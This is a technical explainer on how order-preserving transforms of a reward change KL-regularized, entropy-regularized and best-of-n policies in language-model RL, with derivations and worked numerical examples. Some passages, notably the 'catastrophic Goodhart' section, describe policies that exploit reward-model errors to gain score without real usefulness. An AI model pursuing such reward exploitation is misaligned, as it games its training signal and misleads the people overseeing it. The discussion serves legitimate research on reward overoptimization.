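# How order-preserving changes to a reward alter KL-regularized and other randomized policies

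## Scores, randomized policies and the KL penalty

A reward function assigns a number to each output a system might produce, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Much recent training replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, which might give a maths answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

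Doubling all such scores, or taking their exponentials, preserves the ranking of outputs but often changes the trained model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on raw reward scores and again on a version that flattens out above a chosen reference score, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. For any one prompt, the two versions rank all outputs identically, but the transformed scores gave a better trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the starting model.

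An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect more sharply. It used one reward model as the "ground truth", in place of human judgement, and made a second reward by multiplying that model's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This doesn't change the order of outputs within any prompt, so both rewards order every pair correctly. Yet Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, learned from them at different speeds. Over the six epochs, training with the second reward raised the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than training with learned reward models that ordered a third or more of the pairs wrongly, measured on the starting model's own outputs.

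### Ranks and gaps

A *policy* is a model's probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability of output y and r(y) is its reward. A *strictly increasing transform* of the scores is a function f such that f(s) > f(t) whenever s > t, so higher scores stay higher. Squaring is one example if no score is negative.

A *positive affine transform* is an order-preserving change of the form a·r + b, with a above zero. It also preserves the ratios between score gaps. If three outputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, the upper gap is twice the lower one. Under 3r + 5 the scores become 8, 11 and 17, and the upper gap (6) is still twice the lower (3). Squaring the original scores gives 1, 4 and 16, which keeps the order but makes the upper gap (12) four times the lower (3).

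*Ordinal information* is which of two outputs scores higher, but not by how much. *Cardinal information* is how large the score gaps are relative to one another. Accuracy, which most reward-model benchmarks report, is purely ordinal because it is the share of output pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Razin and colleagues contrast accuracy with the variance of the reward under the policy, which equals half the average squared score difference between two independently sampled outputs. The variance depends on the size of the gaps, so multiplying every score by c multiplies it by c².

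When a checker has only two possible scores, every strictly increasing transform of them acts as a positive affine one, because there is only one gap between scores and so no ratios of gaps to change. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, scores a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one −1. Other developers use 1 and 0, which the transform 2r − 1 converts to 1 and −1.

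### When the best output stays best

For the choice of a single best output, the gaps are irrelevant. The proof takes two lines:

Let m be an output with the highest score, so r(m) ≥ r(y) for every y. Then f(r(m)) ≥ f(r(y)) for every y, and any output that scored strictly below m still does.

The last clause rules out new ties, so the set of top-scoring outputs stays the same. The argument assumes that each output has one fixed score and that the chooser can settle on a single output without penalty. Best-of-n makes this kind of choice among the n outputs it draws, keeping the one with the highest score.

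Allowing a policy to randomize does not by itself change the result. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest score in it. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if one output has the top score, the only policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability there, and that if several outputs tie for the top score, infinitely many policies are optimal, because the probability can be split among the tied outputs in any proportion. A strictly increasing transform of the scores keeps the same outputs at the top, so the same policies remain optimal.

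The result no longer holds when the scores are noisy. Suppose that output A always receives a reward of 1, while output B receives 0 or 1.8 with equal chance, perhaps because raters disagree about it. On the raw scale A wins, with a mean of 1 against 0.9. After squaring, B wins, because its mean is (0 + 3.24)/2 = 1.62 while A's is still 1. Squaring keeps the individual scores in the same order, but the mean of the squares is not the square of the mean. Averaging over the raters before squaring would keep A ahead, 1 to 0.81. A positive affine transform preserves the ranking whether it is applied before or after averaging, since the mean of a·r + b is a times the mean of r, plus b. The same problem arises when rewards are summed over several steps and the transform acts on each step separately. For example, 1 + 1 beats 0 + 1.8, but squaring each reward changes the totals to 2 and 3.24, which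 reverses the order.

The same arithmetic applies to policies, even when the scores have no noise. Suppose one policy always produces an output worth 1, and another splits evenly between outputs worth 0 and 1.8. The first has the higher average raw score (1 versus 0.9), but the second has the higher average squared score (1.62 versus 1). This difference matters only when something keeps the policy from always producing the 1.8 output, which would beat both.

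### Reasons to keep a distribution

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so its initial policy spreads probability over an enormous number of outputs. Training could in principle reduce this to a single output per prompt. Developers mostly try to prevent that, partly because they do not trust the scores. A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, and its scores can be badly wrong for outputs very different from those. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), unrestrained maximization can collapse the policy onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Staying close to the starting model is also meant to keep the policy from drifting away from normal language and forgetting earlier abilities, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

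Variety is also useful in itself. Someone with a hard maths problem can sample a hundred attempts and check them all, which is pointless if the attempts are identical. Dymetman describes how training models against a checker improves accuracy on one attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes below that of the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the expected-reward objective itself. That fits the argument above, since the average score is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring outputs.

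Keeping the policy close to the starting model is useful with a learned reward model, because nobody has yet built a reward for open-ended text that captures everything people care about. With such a reward, a single best answer would be hard to fault, and the reward could include variety for a user who wanted ten different answers. It is therefore reasonable to see closeness to the starting model as a stopgap until such a reward exists.

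### The KL-regularized objective

The usual restraint is a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, written π_ref, which is the starting model (in RLHF, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers). The *KL divergence* measures the departure as the expected log ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken under the trained policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

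The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two outputs and the trained policy splits it 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance. If the trained policy puts any probability on an output that has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite.

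The *KL-regularized objective* subtracts this penalty from the expected reward, with a weight β:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximizes the average of J over prompts. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, and at β = 0 J is just the expected reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that the same formula covers human-preference rewards and automatic checkers, which differ only in the source of r. In practice, training only approximates J. Algorithms can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that some common ways of using this estimate systematically push the model in the wrong direction.

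A small calculation shows why the ranking of outputs no longer determines which policy is best. Two outputs have scores 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The table compares three candidate policies, first on these scores and then on the same scores multiplied by 4.

| Probability on the better output | KL penalty | J with scores 1 and 0 | J with scores 4 and 0 |
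|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 3.23 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

On the original scores, the 90% policy beats the certain one. The multiplication preserves the order of the rewards, but it makes the certain policy score higher than the 90% policy. It stretches the rewards and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the reward gained by moving from 90% to certainty now exceeds the added penalty for moving further from the reference.

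Razin and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 0.05 throughout their experiment, so dividing the scores by 1,000 on half the prompts made the penalty on those prompts a thousand times heavier relative to the reward. Their own explanation is that a reward that barely separates the likely outputs produces tiny gradients, which slow training. Both effects come from the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

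The tilted policy, which maximizes J, is random whenever the reference is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning without the penalty, where theorists typically need to consider only deterministic policies. But a random policy can still produce little variety, because an output can have positive probability and be too unlikely for anyone ever to sample. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the optimum's positive probabilities that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs, whereas GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, observe that with a β of around 0.001 the optimum is in effect a single solution. The mathematics is the same in both papers, and how much variety remains depends on β and on the gaps.

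Reinforcement learning outside language models often uses an *entropy bonus* instead, which rewards a policy for being spread out. The policy maximizes E_π[r(y)] + β · H(π), where the entropy H(π) is −Σ_y π(y) · log π(y). Up to a constant, this is the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the identity −KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y). If the reference gives each of N outputs the probability 1/N, the last term is −log N for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A uniform reference is a poor choice for text because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, and Razin and colleagues remark that entropy bonuses often bring no noticeable improvement in language generation because there are so many possible outputs.

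Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF implementations as of 2026, but it is far from universal in the training of reasoning models. *DAPO* drops it, arguing that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a checker verifies the answers, there is no learned reward model to protect, so the penalty may only hinder training. Experimental results are more mixed. *APO* (2025) reports that removing the penalty improved a model's results on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, for most of training, but consistently worsened its results on general benchmarks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy,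 a tradeoff that is worthwhile when the base model is already capable but not when it is weak.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

If the gaps matter, it matters where they come from. Most reward models in RLHF learn from pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one, and the standard way of turning such choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that the log odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards:

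P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 1 thus means that the higher-scoring output is preferred about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so, as Wang and colleagues note, a constant added to all the scores for one prompt cannot be detected from the data. The size of a gap has a definite meaning in this model, though not always an intuitive one. If two outputs beat the same rival 99% and 99.9% of the time, their rewards differ by about 2.3, the same gap as when one output beats another 91% of the time. Squaring or flattening the scores keeps their order, but the gaps no longer have this meaning.

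## Computing the KL-regularized optimum before and after a transform

The table of candidate policies above leaves out the best one. With scores 1 and 0, the policy that maximizes J puts about 73% on the better output and reaches J = 0.62, against 0.53 for the 90% policy. Finding it takes no search, because the maximizer has a closed form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

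This is the *tilted policy*. It multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by Z, the *partition function*, so that the results sum to one. In physics, the same form is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory, where Kappen and Todorov each arrived at it in the 2000s. He remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

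### Deriving the tilted policy

The proof starts from the divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the tilt. Substituting the formula for π\* and expanding the logarithm gives

KL(π ‖ π\*) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ] = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging turns this into a statement about the objective:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

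The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only maximizer and the maximum J is β · log Z. In the two-output case, Z is (e + 1)/2, or 1.859, and log Z is the 0.62 above. The 90% policy has a divergence of 0.088 from the tilt, which is exactly how far its J falls below the maximum.

Fan uses a more common derivation, which sets the derivative of J to zero with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives the same formula, but the identity is more useful because it ranks all policies, not only the best one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the identity to measure regret. A policy's regret is the gap between its J and the best possible J, and it equals β times the policy's divergence from the tilt. In the paper on binary rewards, Dymetman applies the identity to models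 that cannot represent the tilt exactly. For such a model, maximizing J means finding the representable policy with the smallest divergence KL(π ‖ π\*).

### The log-odds formula

Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute directly for a real language model. Comparing two outputs avoids the problem. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes the optimum as log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and the constant cancels on subtracting one output from another:

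log( π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

At the KL-regularized optimum, the log odds between two outputs y₁ and y₂ equal their log odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap r(y₁) − r(y₂) divided by β. Applying a transform f to the reward changes only the gap, which becomes f(r(y₁)) − f(r(y₂)).

A strictly increasing transform f preserves the order of the ratios π\*(y)/π_ref(y), the factors by which training multiplies each output's probability. Each ratio equals exp(f(r(y))/β)/Z, so higher-scoring outputs always get a larger factor. The transform can still change the order of the probabilities themselves. If y₁ scores higher than y₂ but is less likely under π_ref, it becomes the more likely of the two under the tilted policy π\* only when f(r(y₁)) − f(r(y₂)) exceeds β · log( π_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₁) ). A transform that shrinks the gap below that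 threshold leaves y₁ less likely than y₂.

### Which transforms a change of β can reproduce

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves the penalty unchanged. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. The same argument works for any form of penalty, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) relies on this property for a broad family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.

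Multiplying every score by a positive number a is the same as dividing β by a. Taking a out of the objective shows why:

a · E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = a · ( E_π[r(y)] − (β/a) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

The factor a outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is optimal. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the reward's scale.

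These two cases cover the positive affine transforms, and with three or more score levels nothing else qualifies. Suppose that training on f(r) with weight β gives the same policy as training on r with some other weight β′. The reference log odds are the same on both sides, so the formula requires, for every pair of outputs that the reference can produce,

( f(r(y₁)) − f(r(y₂)) ) / β = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β′

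Each gap in f(r) must then be the same multiple, β/β′, of the corresponding gap in r, so f must be a positive affine transform on those scores. If the scores 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 4, the lower gap requires β′ = β and the upper gap requires β′ = β/3, so no single β′ satisfies both.

The proof concerns only the scores that occur for a given prompt, so a function that is a straight line up to 10 and bends above it acts as an affine transform on any prompt whose outputs all score below 10. But training normally uses one β for all prompts, and a transform that is affine on each prompt can require a different β for each. If one prompt's outputs score 0 or 1 and another's score 1 or 2, squaring leaves the first gap at 1 and widens the second to 3, so no single β reproduces the result on both. Similarly, the reward that Razin and colleagues scaled by 0.001 on half the prompts was a rescaling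 on every prompt but was not equivalent to any one choice of β.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. With the raw scores, the unnormalized weights are 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 · e¹ = 0.815 and 0.2 · e² = 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

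Squaring turns the scores into 0, 1 and 4, so only C's weight changes, to 0.2 · e⁴ = 10.92. The transform 1 − exp(−r), which flattens out as the score rises, turns them into 0, 0.632 and 0.865. The table's last column gives J for each policy, calculated with the raw scores even if the policy was computed from transformed ones.

| Scores used in training | A | B | C | KL from reference | J on raw scores |
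|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.70 |
| r | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| r² | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.892 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| 1 − exp(−r) | 0.325 | 0.367 | 0.308 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

All three versions of the reward rank C first, B second and A third, but under the last one B becomes the most probable output. B's log-probability under the reference is higher than C's by log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405, and the transform cuts C's lead in score from 1 to 0.233, which is too small to offset that difference. C still gains the most in proportion, rising to 1.54 times its reference probability, compared with 1.22 times for B.

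With the raw scores, B does not rank first at any β, because it beats A only when β is below 1.96 and beats C only when β is above 2.47. As β falls, the top-ranked option changes from A to C at about 2.18.

Changing β on the raw scores also can't reproduce the policy that the squared scores give. Lowering β to 0.38 matches C's probability of 0.892, but it leaves B at 0.096 and A at 0.011, where squaring gives 0.067 and 0.041. The policies differ because a smaller β magnifies both gaps between scores, while squaring leaves the gap between A and B unchanged.

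On the raw objective, the squared-score policy does barely better than no training (0.72 against 0.70). Its average raw score is higher than the raw-score policy's (1.85 against 1.35), but its KL penalty is more than three times as large. These results don't settle whether squaring is worse, because a fair comparison would tune β separately for each transform until the policies have the same KL divergence from the reference.

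Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence has the same effect on the optimum as a nonlinear, order-preserving transform of the reward, which changing the penalty's weight β cannot reproduce. Some methods make this swap and penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π), usually called the forward KL. The optimum is then β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant above every score that makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the ordinary penalty gives the same policy if the reward becomes −β · log(λ − r). This transform is strictly increasing and strictly convex, so it widens the gaps near the top relative to those lower down. The inverse transform compresses the gaps near the top. In the example, it is 2.793 · (1 − exp(−r)), and training on that reward with the forward penalty gives back the probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

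### How closely trained models follow the formula

Finite training approaches the tilt but may not reach it. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, using two tasks small enough to estimate every probability by sampling. In one, the model chose the next of eight safety tests to run, and in the other it chose the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. They trained for eight rounds and reset the reference to the current model after each. If every round reached its optimum, the exponential factors would multiply, so m rounds at β₀ would give the same policy as a single run from the original model at β₀/m.

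The predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 on the safety task and 0.89 on the physics task. Song and Zhu had to fit one scale factor per task to get this agreement, because the models had moved only as far as the formula predicts for a larger β, about 3.0 times the nominal value on the safety task and 3.5 times on the physics task. They attributed this to too few training steps. In further runs on the safety task with a heavier penalty (β₀ of 1.5 or more), where the optimum lies closer to the starting point, the factor was close to 1.

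In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) report a small experiment with direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Quality improved about half as much as it would under the tilt at the same KL.

So the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. A single scale factor is a mild error here, since it acts like a different β and leaves the ratios between the gaps unchanged. It could not by itself produce or hide the effect of a non-affine transform.

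### Binary rewards, ties and small β

When an automatic checker scores answers 1 or 0, the only reward gap is 1, so the tilted policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference odds times exp(1/β). If the reference is correct 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, requires multiplying them by 81, so β must be 1/log 81, or about 0.23. Dymetman recommends setting β this way, by solving for the value that gives a target success rate.

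Any strictly increasing transform f of a binary reward changes only the exponent, from 1/β to (f(1) − f(0))/β. The effect can still be large if β is held fixed. Scoring answers 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the gap, so at the same β of 0.23 the odds of success rise by a factor of 81² = 6,561, which gives a success rate of 99.9% instead of 90%.

Two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative odds as under the reference model, for any transform f and any β. Their scores stay equal under f, so the gap term in the log-odds formula is zero. If the reference model writes one correct proof fifty times as often as another with the same score, the tilted policy does too. Making the two proofs equally likely requires a reward that depends on something besides the score, such as how likely each output already is.

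This holds for the regularized optimum but not for training without the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses gradient training on expected reward alone and finds that it comes to favor one equally good output over another. The update to each output is proportional to its current probability, so the output that is slightly more likely gets a larger update, and the gap between the two keeps growing.

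As β approaches zero, so does the probability of every output below the top score, because its odds against a top-scoring output contain the factor exp(−gap/β). The policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Of all policies that produce only top-scoring outputs, this one is closest to the reference in KL. An arbitrarily small penalty therefore determines how outputs tied for the top score share the probability, which β = 0 leaves open. The limit is the same for every strictly increasing transform, since they all keep the same outputs on top.

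A transform does change how fast the policy approaches the maximum reward as β shrinks. For small β, Song and Zhu show that the expected reward falls short of the maximum by about Δ · (q₁/q₀) · exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the top two score levels and q₀ and q₁ are the reference probabilities of those levels. Only the top gap appears in the exponent. In the A, B, C example at β = 0.1, the policy puts 99.99% of its probability on C under the raw scores and 87% under 1 − exp(−r).

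The limit assumes a model that can represent any distribution, which real models can't do. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and divides that probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. A second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% on a single answer. Once β is small enough, the second policy has the higher J, because its expected reward is still 0.05 higher while its larger penalty shrinks with β. If these are the best policies a model can represent, lowering β moves it away from the diverse limit and towards repeating one answer.

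### When no optimum exists

The discussion so far assumes that Z is finite. This is always true when there are finitely many outputs, as with a language model that has a maximum output length. With infinitely many outputs, Z may be infinite, so papers that allow them add a condition. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) directly assumes that Z is finite. Fan assumes that the reward is bounded above, which is enough because Z is at most exp(m/β) if no score exceeds m.

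Suppose the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reference gives output n probability 1/2ⁿ, and output n scores n. The terms of Z are then (e^(1/β)/2)ⁿ, and their sum is finite only if β is above 1/log 2, or about 1.44. At or below that value there is no best policy. Tilting the reference over the first N outputs and giving the rest zero probability produces a policy whose J is β times the logarithm of the sum of the first N terms. This J grows without limit as N increases, so for any policy there is a better one.

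An order-preserving transform can remove the optimum or restore it. Squaring the scores in this example makes Z infinite for every β. The bounded transform 1 − exp(−r) makes Z finite for every β, since no score can then exceed 1. Boundedness is sufficient for a finite Z but not necessary, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) observes about transforms in general. For example, replacing n with log n, which is unbounded, also gives a finite Z for every β here, because the reference probabilities shrink much faster than exp(log(n)/β) grows.

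The tilt can fail to be an optimum even when Z is finite. Its expected reward and its divergence from the reference can both be infinite, which makes J undefined (infinity minus infinity). Choi and colleagues rule this out by requiring the reference average of (1 + |r|) · exp(r/β) to be finite, a slightly stronger condition than finite Z.

Bounding the reward doesn't guarantee a finite partition function if the regularizer is a plain entropy bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the optimum for that objective, and its partition function is Σ_y exp(r(y)/α), where α is the weight on the entropy. This sum has no reference probabilities to shrink its terms. If there are infinitely many outputs and their rewards stay above some floor, the sum is infinite however the transform changes high rewards.

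An infinite Z is a practical danger because the KL penalty can then fail to limit the reward, even if the policy has to stay close to the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved an early version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward *heavy-tailed* if, under the reference policy, the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. Z is then infinite for every β. They proved that if a heavy-tailed reward has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

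The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs. This raises the expected reward by roughly c or more, because the policy scores above t with probability c/t. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

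The expected reward can stay high while the KL becomes very small. Suppose all scores are positive, p = 1/t³, and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy produces an output above the threshold 1% of the time, its expected reward is at least 10, and its KL is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it produces such an output 0.001% of the time, its expected reward is still at least 10, and its KL is 0.0003. With the lighter tail p = exp(−t), the KL at t = 1,000 would be nearly 10.

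A learned reward is the true value of an output plus an error. If the error has the heavy tail, the extreme scores are nearly all error, and the policies in the theorem gain enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

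The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They sampled scores from two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and most of the samples looked close to a normal distribution. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that output the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 from Llama 2-chat, their base model, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

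They also note that a model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. An optimum therefore exists, but it may not be sensible. By the log-odds formula, an output with a reference probability of one in 10¹⁸ becomes as likely as all the others combined once its score exceeds theirs by about 41β. At the β of 0.05 that Razin and colleagues used, that lead is about two points.

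Bounding the reward removes the danger in the theorem, provided that the bound applies to each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the *expected* reward makes the problem worse when the error is heavy-tailed. A tiny departure from the reference can then bring the bounded term close to its ceiling, so all near-optimal policies stay close to the reference and gain almost none of the improvement that training was meant to produce. Bounding also has a drawback when large scores are real. In their example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if a transform squeezed its profits into a fixed range.

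### Rewards spread over several steps

A response to a prompt can be treated as a single choice with one score. In many reinforcement learning problems, the agent instead receives a reward after each action, and its actions affect which states come next. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to the reward preserve the policy in that setting. Their reward depends on the current state s, the action and the next state s′, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step.

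They consider two kinds of randomized policy. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(A(s, a)/β), where the advantage A(s, a) is the action's long-run value minus the best action's, assuming optimal choices afterwards. A *maximum-causal-entropy* policy maximizes the total discounted reward plus β times the entropy of its choices at each step. For a fixed environment and a fixed β, they prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when a combination of two operations turns one into the other. They prove the same for the maximum-causal-entropy policy.

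The first operation is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. In a one-step problem, this is the per-prompt shift.

The other is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 can become 0 and 2. Neither operation multiplies the reward by a constant, which would change the policy because β is fixed here.

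The result also holds with a KL penalty. By the identity in the previous section, a KL penalty at each step equals an entropy bonus plus β · log π_ref added to that step's reward. Potential shaping and redistribution both only add terms to the reward, so this extra term doesn't affect them. When a language model generates text token by token, the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Because this transition is deterministic, there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping is the only operation that remains.

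Optimal policies tolerate far more. Skalse and colleagues proved that a new reward R₂ keeps the same set of optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Here Ψ serves as the new long-run value of each state. In a one-step problem the condition says that the best actions must still tie for first place and that everything else can take any lower value. The A, B, C scores could change from 0, 1, 2 to 1, 0, 2, which reverses A and B, and C would remain the only optimal choice. The tilted policy at β = 1 would move from 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471.

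In a one-step problem, every strictly increasing transform belongs to the larger set. Over several steps, some do not. For example, squaring each reward makes rewards of 0 and 1.8 total more than rewards of 1 and 1, reversing their original order. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that data showing only which of two courses of action is better are not enough to find an optimal policy in an environment that involves chance.

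These invariances also hold only for a given environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis and point out that earlier work missed part of the ambiguity by assuming that rewards do not depend on the next state. The 2023 paper shows that, starting from any reward, a redistribution that doesn't affect the policy in one environment can give an action any average reward in a second environment, wherever the action's next-state probabilities differ between the two.

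## Telling methods that use only ranks from methods that use score gaps

Maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is only one way to define a randomized policy. Some other definitions depend only on how the reward ranks outputs. We can identify them by replacing every r in the target policy's definition with f(r), keeping the other settings fixed, and checking whether f drops out.

An order-preserving change f to the reward r has no effect on a method whose definition only compares one output's score with another's, because f(r(y)) ≥ f(r(z)) exactly when r(y) ≥ r(z). It usually does affect a method whose definition averages scores, subtracts them, exponentiates them or compares them with a fixed number. One numerical example in which f changes the policy is enough to show that a method uses gaps. A convenient test is to square the scores of outputs A, B and C, which have reference probabilities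 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2. A binary reward is a poor test because it has only one gap.

The test applies to the policy that training aims for. An implementation can still use ranks, for example by computing rank-based advantages, even if the target policy depends on score gaps.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(y) be the quantile reward, the probability that a reference output scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y when the first event happens and the second doesn't. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting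 probabilities:

π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. With n = 2, their probabilities are 0.5² = 0.25, 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. These probabilities depend on the scores only through comparisons, so every strictly increasing f leaves them unchanged.

The transform must be strictly increasing because ties can change the probability of each response. For example, clipping all scores at 1 makes B and C tie. If best-of-2 breaks ties at random, it then returns B with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.30. A transform that flattens out can also create ties if the computer rounds two high scores to the same number.

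When every output is very unlikely, as with long texts, F and F⁻ are almost equal, so best-of-n multiplies each output's reference probability by about n · F(y)^(n−1). On the quantile scale, where reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the selected output's quantile u has density n · u^(n−1).

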